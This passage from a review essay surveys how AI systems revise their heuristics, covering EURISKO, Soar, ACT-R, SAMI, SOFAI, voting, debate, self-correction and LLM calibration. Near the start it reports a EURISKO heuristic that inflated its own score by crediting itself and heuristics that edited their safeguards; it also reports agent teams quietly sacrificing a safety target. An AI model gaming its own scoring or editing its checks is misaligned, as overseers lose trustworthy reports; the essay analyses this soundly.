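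But Lenat did much of the testing himself. After every 12 hours or so of running time, he went through the results, deleted heuristics he considered invalid and rewarded those he liked. The program ran for 1,300 hours on this game, or about a hundred inspections. Lenat credited himself with about 60% of the victory and the program with 40%, and said neither could have won alone. Following an early criticism by their co-author Jürgen Schmidhuber, Ren and colleagues conclude that EURISKO depended heavily on its user for evaluation and had no truly autonomous way to work out which heuristics deserved credit.

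When EURISKO assigned credit by itself, one new heuristic, H59, quickly reached a worth of 999. Lenat found that H59 added its own name to the list of discoverers whenever the program made a valuable conjecture. The heuristics could edit any safeguard he wrote, so he finally put the safeguards in a small part of the code that they could not edit. Lenat had also made the main control loop editable, but the program's attempts to modify it always led to bugs. A system that rewrites its own heuristics therefore needs limits on what it can edit, at least around the scoring code, because a heuristic that can change how it is scored can raise its score more easily that way than by being useful.

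### Soar and ACT-R: adding rules

Soar and ACT-R are more conservative designs. They are *cognitive architectures*, fixed sets of memories and processes meant to support many kinds of thinking. Researchers use ACT-R mainly to model human behaviour and Soar mainly to build AI agents. *An Analysis and Comparison of ACT-R and Soar* (Laird, 2022) shows that both keep skills in a separate memory, as rules with conditions and actions, and that both learn new rules from experience.

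Soar learns when it gets stuck. It may have no action to propose, several actions and no basis for choosing among them, or a chosen action that it can't carry out. Each of these is an *impasse*. Soar then creates a substate, a separate workspace that includes a description of the impasse, and works on the problem there. For example, a robot might reach a fork and have no rule for which way to go. In the substate, it works through both routes and finds that the left one is shorter. Soar traces which rules and memories contributed to this result and combines them into a new rule to prefer the left route in that situation. The next time, the new rule applies and the impasse doesn't occur. This mechanism, called *chunking*, handles the signal, the trace and the lasting change together, because the type of impasse shows what knowledge was missing.

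ACT-R instead merges pairs of rules that fire one after the other. A model of a child doing arithmetic might have one rule that looks up 3 + 4 in memory and another that gives the retrieved answer. The merged rule answers "seven" without the lookup. It starts with a low *utility*, the number ACT-R uses to choose among applicable rules, and gains some each time the model creates the same rule again. It replaces the original pair only after enough repetitions, whereas Soar can use a new rule right away. The repetitions mainly show that the situation keeps coming up, not that the answer is right.

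Rewards provide a better check. When a reward arrives, ACT-R updates the utility of every rule that has fired since the last one. A useless rule can get credit if it fired alongside good ones, but over many tasks the difference between them should show in their utilities.

These mechanisms rarely repair a faulty rule. Chunking and merging both summarize reasoning the system could already do, so if that reasoning was wrong, the new rule will run faster but still be wrong. *Decomposed Inductive Procedure Learning* (2021) describes one common use of chunking as "speed-up learning". It adds that researchers have often used rewards to adjust the utilities of existing rules, and in some cases to correct what the system knew.

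Agents in both architectures also can't rewrite the learning process itself. The modules and their connections are fixed, and Laird describes a "wall" between an agent's knowledge and the numbers the architecture keeps about that knowledge. An agent can't read the utilities of its own rules, and it can change them only indirectly, through what it does. No rule can therefore promote itself as directly as H59 did, but the protection is incomplete because rules can compute the rewards on which the utilities depend. Laird considers letting agents read some of these numbers, for instance to judge how far to trust a memory, but he thinks letting agents change them is more problematic.

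Even so, few LLM agents do what Soar does. Fan and Lan looked at 42 recent systems and found many of the individual pieces, such as diagnosing a failure or saving a skill. They found none that recognizes a specific type of impasse, works on it in an isolated substate and compiles the solution into something reusable. Their gradings are provisional, but the gap they describe is plausible. An agent that only retries after an error has detected a failure and may find a correct answer, but it still has to solve the same problem from scratch next time.

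### Choosing which module should learn

A system with many modules needs a way to decide which of them to change after an error. Kawato and Cortese (2021), in *From internal models toward metacognitive AI*, propose that the brain does this by having each module check itself.

In their model, every module contains two opposite models of some part of the world. For movement, an *inverse model* takes a desired movement and computes the muscle command, and a *forward model* takes the command and predicts the resulting movement. If both are accurate, the prediction will match the desired movement. The module can detect a mismatch without a teacher. A mismatch shows that at least one of the two models is wrong, or that the module doesn't suit the situation, as when a module for moving the foot is given a task for the eyes.

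Each module also predicts rewards, and the model combines the two kinds of error:

e² = ‖x − x̂‖² + w · δ²

Here x and x̂ are the results from the two opposite models, δ is the error in predicting the reward, and w sets how much the reward counts. The prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain, then compares all the modules and gives each a *responsibility signal*:

responsibility = exp(−e²/σ²) / (the sum of exp(−e²/σ²) over all modules)

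The constant σ controls how sharply the signal favours the best module. If two modules have e²/σ² values of 1 and 3, the first gets about 88% of the responsibility and the second about 12%, so the first has most of the influence on the action and does most of the learning. For the more abstract modules, the model also multiplies the responsibility by an advance guess about which modules suit the situation.

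This arrangement helps with the trace and also protects retention. A module for using chopsticks hardly changes while its owner is learning to ski. But agreement within a module doesn't prove that the module is right, because two models can share a mistake that only the reward term would reveal. A side effect of the rule is that a module that does badly everywhere gets little responsibility and so learns little, even if it needs repair the most.

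Kawato and Cortese also favour modules because they may explain how animals learn from so few examples. A classical estimate puts a learner's error on new cases at roughly the number of its adjustable parameters divided by twice the number of training examples. To reach an error of 0.05, a learner with 1,000 parameters would need 10,000 examples, while a module with 100 parameters would need 1,000. They acknowledge that newer theory, prompted by the success of deep learning, puts a much weaker constraint on the number of examples, which weakens this argument for modules.

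Their evidence comes from a brain-scanning experiment by Cortese and colleagues. Participants had to choose between two actions, and the right choice depended on patterns in their own brain activity that they were unaware of. They learned to choose correctly within several hundred trials, and those whose confidence better matched their accuracy on a perceptual task learned more effectively. This fits the model, but it also fits other accounts in which metacognition helps learning, and it doesn't show that the brain contains these paired modules. Kawato and Cortese present the model as a possible basis for future AI and don't report building such a system.

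### SAMI: finding the fault without fixing it

SAMI, a program at the Georgia Institute of Technology, introduces online students to others with similar interests and has had more than 11,000 users. A ChatGPT model reads each student's introductory post and picks out facts such as hobbies and home city, which SAMI stores and uses to find matches. *A Metacognitive Architecture for Correcting LLM Errors in AI Agents* (Kim, Islam and Goel, 2026) describes a second layer added to SAMI to deal with the model's mistakes.

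The second layer has a description of each task SAMI performs, including its inputs, outputs and method. Suppose SAMI has recorded that a student lives in Seoul, and she replies that this is wrong. The second layer compares her message with the task descriptions and picks the closest match, here the task of extracting facts from posts. It retrieves her original post, has ChatGPT classify the error, and looks up the repair in a library the researchers wrote. Finally, it corrects her city to Atlanta and explains what it did.

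Kim and colleagues tested this on 20 cases based on real student data, with errors they inserted in most of them. SAMI got everything right in 15 cases. It identified the task and the type of error correctly in 75% of cases, made the right repair in 90% and gave a correct explanation in all of them. Tracing was the weakest step, mainly because the feedback was kept as short as real users' feedback tends to be. In a preliminary check with more detailed feedback, SAMI succeeded in all 20 cases. The exact percentages mean little with so few cases, but SAMI sometimes repaired a record without correctly diagnosing the error.

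SAMI repairs a stored fact. Even if it correctly traces an error to the extraction step's misreading of a post, it leaves that step unchanged. When the next student mentions a city where she used to live, the same ChatGPT model will read her post the same way and may make the same mistake. In Ren and colleagues' notation, m has changed and the change lasts, but SAMI has only made a correction. Some of the program's heuristics did improve over the years. At one point it matched students merely because they were enrolled in the same course, which was true of everyone in the forum, and people fixed that by rewriting the software.

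### SOFAI: mostly selection

IBM researchers and their collaborators designed SOFAI, short for "Slow and Fast AI", to choose between a fast solver that answers from past experience and a slow one that reasons step by step. *Thinking Fast and Slow in AI* (Bergamaschi Ganapini, Campbell and colleagues, 2021) describes the original design, in which the fast solver always goes first and reports its confidence. A metacognitive module then makes a quick check and accepts the answer if the confidence is high enough for what is at stake, or if there is no time for anything else. Otherwise it makes a more careful estimate and calls the slow solver only if the expected gain outweighs the expected effort. This is close to the rule in Lieder and Griffiths's theory of how people choose strategies, which subtracts the effort a strategy takes from its reward. Both rules select from available methods.

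*Fast, slow, and metacognitive thinking in AI* (Bergamaschi Ganapini, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) describes a later version that also learns while finding routes across grids with hidden penalties. The system stores the outcome of every move, and the fast solver uses these records to choose better moves. Between tasks, the metacognitive module replays old problems using only the slow solver. If the slow solver would have done better, the module adjusts its settings to call it more often.

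The researchers ran 500 routes on each of ten grids. With a fast solver that moved at random a quarter of the time, SOFAI averaged 70 milliseconds per route and scored −122. The slow solver alone took 236 milliseconds and scored −208, and the fast solver alone took about 1 millisecond and scored −453. (Scores are mostly negative because every move and every broken constraint loses points.) SOFAI mainly used the slow solver at first and the fast one later, once it had enough experience. When its fast solver made only random moves, SOFAI kept using mostly the slow one.

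SOFAI therefore chooses between methods and also revises its rule for choosing, by changing when it calls the slow solver. The fast solver's stored experience also changes how it moves. But the slow solver never changes, and neither do the procedures the designers wrote for learning and replaying.

A version for language models is closer to selecting a method than to rewriting one. Khandelwal, Rossi and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Coupled with Metacognition Can Outperform Reasoning Models*, paired a small LLM with a model trained to reason at length. In one task, the system had to colour the points of a network so that no two connected points shared a colour. A checker tells the LLM which connections break the rule, and the LLM tries again, up to 15 times in some experiments. If it still fails, the system calls the reasoning model. On the larger networks, the LLM with feedback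 solved many more problems than the reasoning model did alone. The system corrects its answers and can switch models, but the weights stay fixed. The nearest thing to revision is a memory of solved problems, which the LLM can later use as examples.

Keeping the evaluators separate from the solvers makes the system easier for people to revise. In *Can AI learn to second-guess itself?*, an article on IBM's own website, Brodsky says that a company whose guidelines change needs to update only the evaluators.

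### Does revision need modules?

A system can revise its heuristics without storing them as separate pieces, as EURISKO did. Neural networks do this when they learn. After an error, the standard training method works out how much each weight contributed and adjusts all of them a little. The network may round numbers differently afterwards, even though no single weight holds a rounding heuristic. He and Lieder's model of how people discover planning strategies works the same way on a small scale.

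Even the improvement procedure can be distributed across a network's weights. Ren and colleagues describe work by Schmidhuber in the early 1990s in which one network learned to set the weights of another. In a later version, a single network received its own errors or rewards as inputs and learned to modify its own weights. Other researchers have since developed this idea in modern networks. Such a network has partly learned how to learn, and it has no separate rule for this that an engineer could identify.

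A test doesn't require modules either, since one can compare the whole system before and after a change. Schmidhuber's "success-story algorithm" undoes self-modifications that haven't led to a lasting increase in the rate of reward, without having to identify why they failed. His Gödel machine, a theoretical design, may rewrite any part of itself, including the part that searches for improvements, but only after proving that the change will increase its expected future reward. This test is far from local, because the proof has to account for every later change the machine might make to itself. Practical systems have had to rely on much weaker evidence.

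Modularity makes revision local and easier to check, but revision is possible without it. Suppose an agent has thirty saved instructions and starts making more mistakes after one of them is edited. A developer can restore the old instruction, rerun the failed tasks and see whether the mistakes go away. If the mistakes came from a training run that changed billions of weights, the developer could restore the old weights, but would also lose everything useful the model had learned in that run. Training can also damage unrelated skills, a problem known as forgetting, and the developer may not know where to look for the damage.

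A system's division into modules can become outdated. EURISKO defined about one new kind of slot for every seven heuristics it found, because the existing slots kept filling up with material that needed sorting. Lenat expected the program to get bogged down if the set of slot kinds couldn't grow. Soar and ACT-R can't add modules to themselves, and SAMI's task descriptions had to be kept up to date by hand. A system that can edit the contents of its modules but not the boundaries between them will have trouble with any fault in how they are divided.

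Some designs use both kinds of storage. Fan and Lan describe CLARION, a cognitive architecture with explicit rules on one level and learned, implicit skills on another. It can train skills from its rules and extract rules from its skills, so it may be able to state and examine a habit it learned through practice.

An LLM agent also combines distributed weights with a scaffold that people can divide up as they like, but its two parts are harder to separate than CLARION's because an instruction in the scaffold works only through the weights. A developer can find and delete "use the calculator for long multiplication" in seconds, but whether the model follows that instruction depends on its training and on everything else in the context. The instruction might also make the model use the calculator for sums it used to get right on its own, or distract it from another instruction. Even after a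 one-line edit, someone has to rerun the agent on other tasks to see what else changed.

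## Does stacking model outputs revise the heuristics underneath?

Even a one-line edit to an agent can have side effects, so many developers leave the models unchanged and combine their outputs instead. They take the most common answer from several models, have models debate, or ask one model to criticize its own draft. These methods often produce better answers, and a group of models questioning one another looks a lot like metacognition. But the improvement can come from correcting or selecting answers alone, so it doesn't show whether the models' heuristics have changed.

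### Why the error doesn't reach the models

In a *feed-forward composition*, outputs pass from one model to the next and nothing comes back to change the earlier ones:

y = g(f₁(x), f₂(x), …, fₙ(x))

Here x is the question, each f is a model with fixed weights, g is whatever combines their outputs, and y is the final answer. The combiner g could be a vote count, a small trained program or another LLM.

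Suppose the market trader asks three LLMs for the price of 14 crates at 14 euros each and takes the majority answer. Each model computes an answer without changing its weights, and a combiner compares the three answers and returns 100. If a customer points out that the total should be 196, the stack can't use that correction to update the models. The combiner receives only their answers, so it can't tell which weights produced them, and it has no way to change those weights.

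Ordinary training would adjust those weights by calculating how much each one contributed to the error. To do this across the trader's stack, a developer would need access to the internals of all three models and a combiner that the calculation can pass through. A vote count doesn't allow this because a tiny change to one weight almost never changes which answer wins, so the calculated contribution of nearly every weight would be zero.

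The next day, the trader asks about 13 crates, and the same three models round the numbers in the same way. Adding more layers wouldn't help, since each new layer also has fixed weights and only passes text forward.

### What a vote can do

Suppose three models are each right 70% of the time and make their errors independently. All three are right on 0.7³ = 34.3% of questions, and exactly two are right on 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 44.1%, so a majority vote is right on 78.4%. With nine such models, it would be right on about 90%. The Marquis de Condorcet worked out this advantage for juries in 1785.

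If the three models instead make exactly the same errors, the vote's accuracy stays at 70%, because whenever one model is wrong, the other two give the same wrong answer. In both cases, each model still gets 30% of the questions wrong, and the vote corrects a model's error only when the other two are right.

Real models fall somewhere between these extremes. Statisticians convert N partly redundant votes into an equivalent number of independent ones:

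N_eff = N / (1 + (N − 1) · ρ)

The average correlation between the voters' errors, ρ, is 0 if the errors are independent and 1 if they are identical. In an example from *Model Capability Dominates* (2026), which covers competition mathematics, eight attempts with a correlation of 0.3 count as only 2.6 independent votes. Adding more attempts can never raise that number above 1/ρ, or 3.3.

*Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026) derives a similar limit for accuracy. In its mathematical model, an LLM's chance of getting a question wrong depends partly on its own luck and partly on a factor that affects all the LLMs, and ρ is the share due to the common factor. If each LLM is right with probability α, a vote among infinitely many of them still fails at the rate

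Φ(Φ⁻¹(1 − α) / √ρ)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With α = 0.7 and ρ = 0.25, this comes to about 15%. So an unlimited supply of these models could take the trader from 70% to 85%, and no further.

### LLMs make many of the same mistakes

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the errors of more than 350 LLMs. In one dataset, 71 models answered about 14,000 multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they picked the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random guessing. Models from the same company made more similar errors, and so did more accurate models, even those from different companies. Mistakes in the answer key may explain some of this agreement, since two good models would both give the right answer and be marked wrong.

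*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) measured how correlated errors affect a panel of LLMs. Nine LLMs from seven developers read 1,000 pairs of sentences and judged whether the second followed from the first, contradicted it, or neither. The correct label was the one most of 100 human annotators had chosen. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.39, so the nine models were worth about 2.2 independent votes. The panel was right on 72.0% of the pairs, and the best single model on 71.8%. All nine models were wrong on 51 pairs. If their errors had been independent, the panel would have been right on about 94% of the pairs, and all nine would have been expected to be wrong on fewer than one. On two other datasets, the best single model beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 percentage points.

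Kohli also tried established ways of combining votes, such as weighting the models by accuracy. Even with access to the correct labels, these methods closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel's accuracy and what it would be if the models' errors were independent. Kohli chose many pairs on which people disagree, so some of the "errors" are defensible readings of an ambiguous sentence. But the best single model matched or beat the panel on all three datasets, and ambiguity alone doesn't explain why nine models would so often settle on the same reading.

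The pattern appears in quite different tasks:

- In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini made forecasts on 568 questions, and their errors had an average correlation of 0.77. By the formula above, the three are worth about 1.2 forecasters. For people in a crowd, the correlation is typically 0.1 to 0.3.
- *Detecting Cryptographically Relevant Software Packages with Collaborative LLMs* (2026) puts the value of five models classifying software at about 1.6 independent ones.
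- In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a vote among fifteen models scored 84.3%, while the best model alone scored 90.5%. Models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. At least one of the fifteen was right on 98.4% of the questions, though some of that is luck, because fifteen attempts at a multiple-choice question will often include the right answer.

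*Model Capability Dominates* tried to make voters' errors more varied on competition mathematics by giving each voter a different strategy, such as trying small cases first or working backwards, but this didn't work. When one model is polled many times, the accuracy of the vote approaches the share of questions on which the model's most common answer is right, according to *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks* (2026). For example, if a model usually rounds 14 × 14 to 100, a vote over a thousand samples will still return 100.

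### A combiner that learns

*Stacked Generalization* (Wolpert, 1992) describes how to train a combiner on programs' past guesses, which vote counting doesn't use. Suppose a developer has several learning programs and a set of example questions with known answers. She sets aside one example, trains the programs on the rest, and records each program's guess for the missing one. She repeats this for every example, which gives her a table of guesses next to the correct answers. She sets examples aside because a program that had memorized the answers would otherwise look perfect. She then trains the combiner on the table and retrains the programs on all the examples. For a new question, the combiner turns the programs' guesses into a final answer.

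Wolpert describes the method as estimating the programs' biases and then filtering them out. Averaging the guesses and always using the guess of the program with the best record are special cases with very simple combiners. *Issues in Stacked Generalization* later reported that the combiner does best when it receives the programs' confidence as well as their predictions. It is then a partial meta-level, which monitors the programs and controls the final answer. But it can't change the programs, which learn from the original examples and get no feedback about the biases it finds.

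Stacking can hide a faulty heuristic. Suppose the trader's three models all round to the nearest ten before multiplying. She sells only one product, at 14 euros a crate, and customers buy 11, 12, 13 or 14 crates. The models always answer 100, while the correct totals are 154, 168, 182 and 196. A combiner that sees only the models' answers could learn to multiply them by 1.75. Its totals would be off by 14 euros on average, compared with 75 for the models, and on any test made from her usual sales, the rounding would appear mostly fixed.

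Then a customer orders 18 crates at 17 euros each. The models round both numbers up to 20 and answer 400, and the combiner turns this into 700. The correct total is 306. The models had been rounding all along, and on this unfamiliar sum the combiner makes their error about four times as large.

More varied examples would help, and so would showing the combiner the original numbers. With the numbers and enough examples, it might learn to multiply, but then it wouldn't need the models. Wolpert notes that having a combiner work directly from the question is the same as running it alone. Either way, someone who uses one of the three models without the combiner will still get 100 for 14 × 14.

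### Mixtures of agents

An LLM can serve as the combiner without being trained for it. In a *mixture-of-agents*, several LLMs answer a question independently, and the LLMs in the next layer each read all the answers and write a better one. After a few layers, a single model writes the final response. Wang, Wang and colleagues (*Mixture-of-Agents Enhances Large Language Model Capabilities*, 2024) built a three-layer mixture from six open-weight models, using only prompts. On AlpacaEval 2.0, a test in which GPT-4 compares a system's responses to 805 instructions with those of a reference model, the mixture won 65.1% of comparisons, against 57.5% for GPT-4o, then the leader.

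The final model did more than choose the best draft, since results were much worse when Wang and colleagues had it pick one of the six answers instead of writing its own. Using different models also helped. In a two-layer version, six different models had a win rate of 61.3%, compared with 56.7% for six samples from one model. However, *Rethinking Mixture-of-Agents* (2025) reports that combining several samples from one strong model beats mixing different models on many benchmarks, particularly when the models differ in quality.

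*VeriMoA* (2025) describes the design as a "structured feed-forward flow" and points out that good solutions can get lost between layers. A later model can improve or spoil an earlier model's draft, but the earlier model's next draft doesn't change in either case.

### Debate

In *multi-agent debate*, the models answer a question, read one another's answers, and answer again, usually for two to five rounds. They exchange only text about the current question, although this back-and-forth may not look feed-forward. In the notation of *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate* (2026), each agent is a function f(x; θᵢ). Only its answer has a round number, because the parameters θᵢ are the same in every round.

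Debate also adds little to a vote. In *Debate or Vote*, Choi, Zhu and Li (2025) ran five copies of a model on seven benchmarks, including tests of arithmetic, medicine, logic and common sense. A single copy of Qwen2.5-7B averaged 72.1%. A vote on the five initial answers raised this to 76.9%, while the best form of debate reached only 73.8%. For Llama-3.1-8B, the figures were 62.0%, 72.4% and 69.9%. On arithmetic, Qwen's vote was 99% accurate, but when every copy could read all the others' answers, accuracy fell to 76% after two rounds of debate and 67% after three.

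They explain this with a simple model of persuasion. Suppose an agent begins with six tallies for the right answer and four for a wrong one, and answers at random in that proportion. It then reads five answers from agents with the same odds and adds a tally for each. On average, three of the five are right, which brings the tallies to nine against six, so the agent still favours the right answer by 60 to 40. Any one debate can move the agent towards the right answer or away from it, but its expected belief stays the same, which makes the process a *martingale*.

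In the theory, agents count opinions without weighing the arguments. This excludes the possibility that a valid proof could persuade agents who would each have got the answer wrong. The language models tested were also small by current standards, although Choi and colleagues found much the same with a 32-billion-parameter model on two of the benchmarks. Debate came out slightly ahead on medical questions, 84.2% to 82.4%, when each agent had a different role, such as doctor or psychologist.

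Information from outside the group does help. When Choi and colleagues locked in every right answer as soon as an agent gave it, average accuracy rose to between 82% and 84%, but this method requires already knowing the answers. When they used the majority opinion in place of the truth, debate reached about 76%, roughly the same as the plain vote.

### Review in a working team

Question-answering benchmarks may not be a fair test of mutual criticism, which people mostly use on longer projects. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) instead gave agents a software project, which was to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient. Meeting both goals was impossible on the data the agents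 had, so they had to decide which to sacrifice. In some runs one agent did the whole job, and in others a manager split it among eight coders, all using the same model.

The teams gave up more safety than the single agents did. With Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for the team's program than for the single agent's, and with Opus 4.7 it was 36 points lower. Srinivasan and colleagues tried assigning a dedicated reviewer to each coder, having coders review one another, and having the manager review everyone. None of these reliably closed the gap, even with instructions to look for safety problems in the whole system. A group chat helped somewhat with the two most capable models. The reliable solution was to put one coder in charge of safety, with permission to edit any file, and to have the manager write a safety specification before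 dividing up the work.

In the transcripts, agents in teams were less likely to test the finished program on real data, to notice that it was missing patients, and to fix it if they did notice. This may explain much of the gap, since the three behaviours statistically accounted for 84% of it. On a second task, a news recommender, they accounted for much less of the gap, and its size varied a lot between models. The experiments used only Claude models.

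The single agent and the coders ran on the same weights, so how the team was organized was enough to change what the model did. The agents reviewed one another's work, but this didn't undo the change. The researchers had to reorganize the team, which the agents hadn't thought to do themselves.

### A model criticizing its own draft

A retry loop in which a model checks its own draft is a stack made from one model. Researchers call this *intrinsic self-correction* if the model gets no outside information, such as test results or search results. In 2023, Huang and colleagues reported that LLMs largely couldn't correct their own reasoning this way and sometimes made it worse. More recent experiments show that the outcome depends on the task and on how good the first answers were.

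Zhang (2026), in *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, tested 29 open-weight models. Revising lowered accuracy for 20 of 28 models on yes/no questions about a text, 10 of 28 on school mathematics, and 9 of 26 on inferring causes from correlations. The net change follows from three numbers:

change = (1 − A) · R − A · H

A is the share of first answers that are right, R is the share of wrong answers that the second attempt repairs, and H is the share of right answers that it ruins. On the yes/no questions, Llama-3.1-70B got 89% right on its first attempt. Its second attempt repaired 35% of the wrong answers and ruined only 5% of the right ones. Because it started with many more right answers than wrong ones, it still lost 159 right answers and gained only 122. With the same rates and a starting accuracy of 50%, it would have gained about 15 percentage points.

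Some of the largest gains may have come mostly from the second pass making up for a poor setup in the first. In Zhang's tests, Llama-3.1-8B went from 17% to 43% on school mathematics problems, but Choi and colleagues measured the same model at 74% on that benchmark with a single attempt.

*When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence in favour of self-correction. It tested five models on logic puzzles that require setting variables to true or false so that every condition holds. Solutions are hard to find but easy to check. A second pass removed 66% of the errors on average and raised Claude Haiku 4.5's accuracy from 76% to 94%. It changed at most 2.1% of answers from right to wrong. On a set of multiple-choice reasoning questions, the same model's accuracy fell from 35.0% to 34.5%. Across about 23 kinds of reasoning problem,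 the gains were larger where LLM judges had rated the answers easier to verify.

Stronger models seem to correct a smaller share of their own errors than weaker models do. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) cites a study by Li that found this pattern. Stav and colleagues' figures for open-ended reasoning problems fit it, with Gemini Pro repairing about 9% of its wrong answers and DeepSeek V3.1 about 22%. Perhaps a strong model's remaining errors are the ones it can't recognize.

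Outside feedback makes correction more dependable. *Can LLMs Correct Themselves?* (2025) found gains with and without it, but steadier ones when the models could consult external resources. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,250 papers, reports that almost every new system of this kind now bases its criticism on something external, such as the results of running the code. The graph-colouring system described earlier works this way.

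A good checker supplies a signal and a test, two of the things a system needs to revise a heuristic, but the loop applies them only to the current answer. Haiku solved many more logic puzzles on its second attempt, but its first attempt at the next puzzle came from the same weights, without the previous puzzle in its context.

### What a stack can do that its parts can't

A defender of stacking could argue that we should judge the whole stack rather than the individual model. Suppose one LLM estimates the trader's total by rounding, another works it out by long multiplication, and a third compares the two and triggers a recount if they are far apart. Together they follow a better procedure than any of them follows alone. If the heuristic belongs to the whole stack, then the trader got a better heuristic without any change to the models' weights. Mixture-of-agents gives this view some support,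 since writing a new answer from six drafts worked better than picking the best of them. So do the sepsis teams, which became safer when one coder took responsibility for the whole program.

This is a fair description of the stack, and for many purposes the stack is what matters. A hospital needs the program to catch sepsis, whichever component does it. But the stack improved when a person added the comparison step or appointed the safety lead. After that, it follows the same procedure on its thousandth question as on its first, however often it has been wrong in between. Wolpert's stack comes closer to revising itself, because its overall procedure changes in response to errors while the combiner is learning. However, that change is in g, and the heuristics underneath stay the same.

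The defender can also point out that text changes how LLMs behave. Wang and colleagues found that models wrote better responses after reading other models' answers, even when those answers were worse than what the models could have produced alone. If a critic writes "don't round both numbers down" and that sentence stays in the conversation, the model may also follow it on the next sum. This revision is temporary because it depends on text in the conversation, as it does when a model writes that it will check every sum from now on.

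### When a stack stops being feed-forward

In a feed-forward stack, nothing that happens during a run changes what the next run starts from, including the weights, the combiner, the standing prompts and any saved memory. The stack stops being feed-forward when its outputs, or feedback on them, can change this starting state. This can happen when the scaffold saves something to a memory that later runs load, or when a developer uses the results to train one of the models or the combiner. Chen and colleagues note that weight updates made on the fly last only for a session, while changes to the scaffold can accumulate indefinitely.

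A practical test is to tell the stack about an error, open a fresh session and ask similar questions many times, since LLM answers vary by chance. If the stack is feed-forward, the error will be as frequent as before.

Some designs are borderline cases. *ReM-MoA* (2026) describes a mixture-of-agents with "reasoning memory", in which later layers read earlier attempts at the same problem, each with a score and a reviewer's comments. If the scaffold deletes these attempts before the next problem, they only lengthen the context. If it keeps them and the stack uses them on later problems, the stack has begun to carry experience forward, although this may be only a lasting correction, as with SAMI's repaired records.

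Shared errors do more harm once results feed back into the models. In Kohli's experiment, when all nine LLMs gave the same answer, it was wrong about 9% of the time. In a feed-forward stack, each of those mistakes makes one answer wrong. If a developer used the unanimous answers as training data, the next model would learn the mistakes too, and the developer would have no dissenting answers to help find them.

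## Can LLMs tell when they are likely to be wrong?

When a customer disputes a bill, the trader's models get an error signal from outside. Most answers come with no such check, so the only warning is the model's own confidence, which helps only if it is lower when the model is wrong. To test this, researchers can ask a model to state its confidence as a number, read the probabilities it assigned to the words of its answer, or give it an option, such as skipping a question, that it should choose only when unsure.

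### Calibration and sensitivity

*Calibration* is how closely a model's confidence matches its accuracy. *Metacognitive sensitivity* is how well its confidence separates its right answers from its wrong ones. Cacioli (2026), in *Do LLMs Know What They Know?*, shows the difference with two imaginary models. The first reports 90% confidence in every answer and gets 90% of them right. It is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help identify the wrong answers. The second reports 95% confidence when it is right and 60% when it is wrong, and gets 80% of its answers right. Its average confidence is 88%, so it is overconfident, but rechecking the answers marked 60% would catch every mistake.

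The usual score for calibration, expected calibration error, groups answers by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy across the groups. The first model gets a perfect 0 and the second gets 16 percentage points, so the less useful model scores better. This can happen with real models too. In a small test in *A Calibration Benchmark for LLM Beliefs Across a Taxonomic Hierarchy*, GPT-4o ranked as the best calibrated because its flat confidence happened to match its flat accuracy.

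A simple measure of sensitivity is how often a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. The first imaginary model would score 50%, the same as a coin flip, and the second 100%. Cacioli tested four open-weight models on trivia questions, and they scored between 76% and 85%. These figures use the probabilities of the words in each answer. Confidence that a model states in words is cruder. Cacioli cites a study by Dai in which more than 78% of models' ratings on a scale from 0 to 100 fell on three round numbers.

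### What a ratio of 0.6 means

Sensitivity depends partly on how good the model is at the task, since strong evidence for an answer makes it easier to be confident in the right places. Psychologists correct for this with signal detection theory. Suppose a model has to say whether statements are true or false. Its ability to tell them apart is *d′* (pronounced "d-prime"):

d′ = z(share of true statements it calls true) − z(share of false statements it calls true)

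The function z converts a share into a number of standard deviations on a bell curve. If the model labels 84% of true statements and 16% of false statements as true, d′ is about 1 − (−1) = 2. If it guesses, d′ is 0.

*Meta-d′* measures how well a model's confidence separates its right answers from its wrong ones. It is the d′ that an ideal observer, whose confidence uses all the evidence behind its answers, would need to separate them equally well. Dividing meta-d′ by the model's d′ gives a measure of efficiency that "normalises for task difficulty" (*Quantisation Reshapes the Metacognitive Geometry of Language Models*, 2026). A ratio of 1 means the model's confidence is as informative as its answers allow. A ratio above 1 means its confidence draws on information that its answers didn't use, as when a person notices a slip just after making it.

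With a d′ of 2 and a ratio of 0.6, meta-d′ is 1.2. An unbiased observer with a d′ of 2 gets about 84% of the statements right, and one with a d′ of 1.2 gets about 73%. So this model answers as well as the first observer, but its confidence is only as informative as the second's would be. *Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI* (2026) describes a ratio below 1 as using only a fraction of the available information. A ratio of 0.6 doesn't mean that the model catches 60% of its errors. The paper also notes recent evidence that the ratio isn't fully independent of ability or of a general tendency to be confident, so comparisons between very different models need some care.

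The ratio also requires a task with two possible answers. Cacioli used it for open-ended trivia in an early version of the study but later dropped it, because on such questions the calculation forces the ratio close to 1. The replacement measures how much knowing the model's confidence reduces uncertainty about whether its answer is right. The reduction was between 15% and 30% for the four models, and all four did worst on science and technology. The models with more informative confidence also gained more accuracy from skipping the answers they were least confident in.

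Cacioli had to correct another result. The early versions reported that the more accurate a model was, the less its confidence indicated whether its answers were right. But the automatic marking had missed many correct answers buried in longer sentences, including 53% of those one model gave. After the correction, the pattern weakened on one set of questions and disappeared on the other.

### The Delegate Game

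LLMs learn from human writing, including people's descriptions of their doubts, so a model can express doubt convincingly whether or not anything inside it corresponds to doubt. Ackerman (2025), in *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs*, avoided this problem with a method from research on animals, which can't report their confidence but can decline a hard trial.

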